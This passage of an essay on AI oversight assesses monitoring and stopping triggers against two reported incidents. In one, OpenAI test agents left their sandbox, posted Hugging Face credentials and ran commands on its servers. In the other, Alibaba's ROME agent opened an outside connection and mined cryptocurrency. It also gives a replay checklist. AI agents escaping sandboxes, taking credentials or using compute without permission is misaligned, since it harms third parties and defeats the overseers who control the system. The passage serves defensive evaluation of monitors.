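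This is good evidence that the reasoning contained signs of the attack and that a monitor can find them. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would catch the next incident. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this behaviour, and it does not say whether the system in its claim includes those improvements. If the system does include them, the result is like testing a classifier on examples that helped to train it.

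OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alerts. False alarms are more likely in a hacking test because the permitted work already looks dangerous. OpenAI says the safety classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. A trigger connected to those classifiers would have stopped the test whether or not any agent had left its sandbox.

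Paging staff also leaves people to decide whether to stop the run, and on 27 June they had an alert and let it continue. OpenAI could provide stronger evidence by keeping the monitor's settings fixed and running it on every transcript from the period, including those of agents that never joined the message board. It could then test the same monitor on an incident that the monitor's developers had not studied.

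### The 30-minute rule in a replay

Under its response plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff must then pause severe activity unless they can rule it a false positive within another 30 minutes, so a pause could take up to an hour. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come by 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that the pause rule would cover an alert from a security tool, but OpenAI describes it for alerts from its reasoning monitors.

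Taking an hour to pause the agents would have been too slow at the start of the breach, because they posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. But a pause within the hour could still have come more than ten hours before they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The new rule might also have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders had found real activity and the rule excuses staff from pausing only when an alert is a false positive. But it applies only to the most severe alerts. OpenAI gives violating a critical security boundary as an example, and is still developing the framework for deciding which other behaviour qualifies.

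OpenAI is also building tools to end a test if nobody answers the page, and to halt every run of a given task or type of agent. The second addresses a serious weakness in OpenAI's response in July. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Other parts of the plan add sensors. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also adding network monitors to detect intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes, and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. A decoy resembles the log of administrator accounts in that harmless work is unlikely to set it off.

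### Alibaba's ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent called ROME, describes an incident at Alibaba in which the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers training the agent. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The training measurements had given no earlier warning.

The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred across several runs, staff compared the alert times with training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent ran code. The agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address and used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had instructed it to do either.

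A trigger on network destinations would have tripped at the first firewall alert, if not before. A power trigger might also have worked, because mining is a different computation from running or training a language model. Kimpson's monitor also reacted to jobs unrelated to AI, so it would probably have caught the mining if the job ran for more than a few seconds on a metered chip and the permitted work was as uniform as in Kimpson's tests. A trigger on total energy would have been less useful, since training already keeps GPUs busy. The Alibaba paper gives no power readings or dates, so nobody outside Alibaba can calculate the margin.

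In both incidents, security telemetry produced early alerts, which staff at first underestimated. Neither account mentions a trigger based on power, so investigators could learn only from the sensors they had, and an incident that only a power meter could reveal might have gone unnoticed. The two incidents therefore do not establish that network sensors and logs are generally better than power meters.

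### A replay checklist

1. Write down each trigger's variable, sensor, threshold and stopping time before studying the incident. If the designer already knows the story, someone who doesn't should set the thresholds.
2. Mark when the first serious harm occurred, and add later harms that a slower trigger could still have prevented.
3. For each trigger, note the trip time and the assumptions behind it, and label every inference.
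4. Calculate the margin, and check that the stop would have reached every running copy.
5. List what the AI could read or edit at the time of the trip, including the sensor's credentials.
6. Run the same triggers on several weeks of permitted work, including any hacking tests, and count the false trips.
7. Continue the replay past the trip to see who would have restarted the system and whether the cause would still have been there.
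8. Repeat the exercise on another incident without changing the thresholds.
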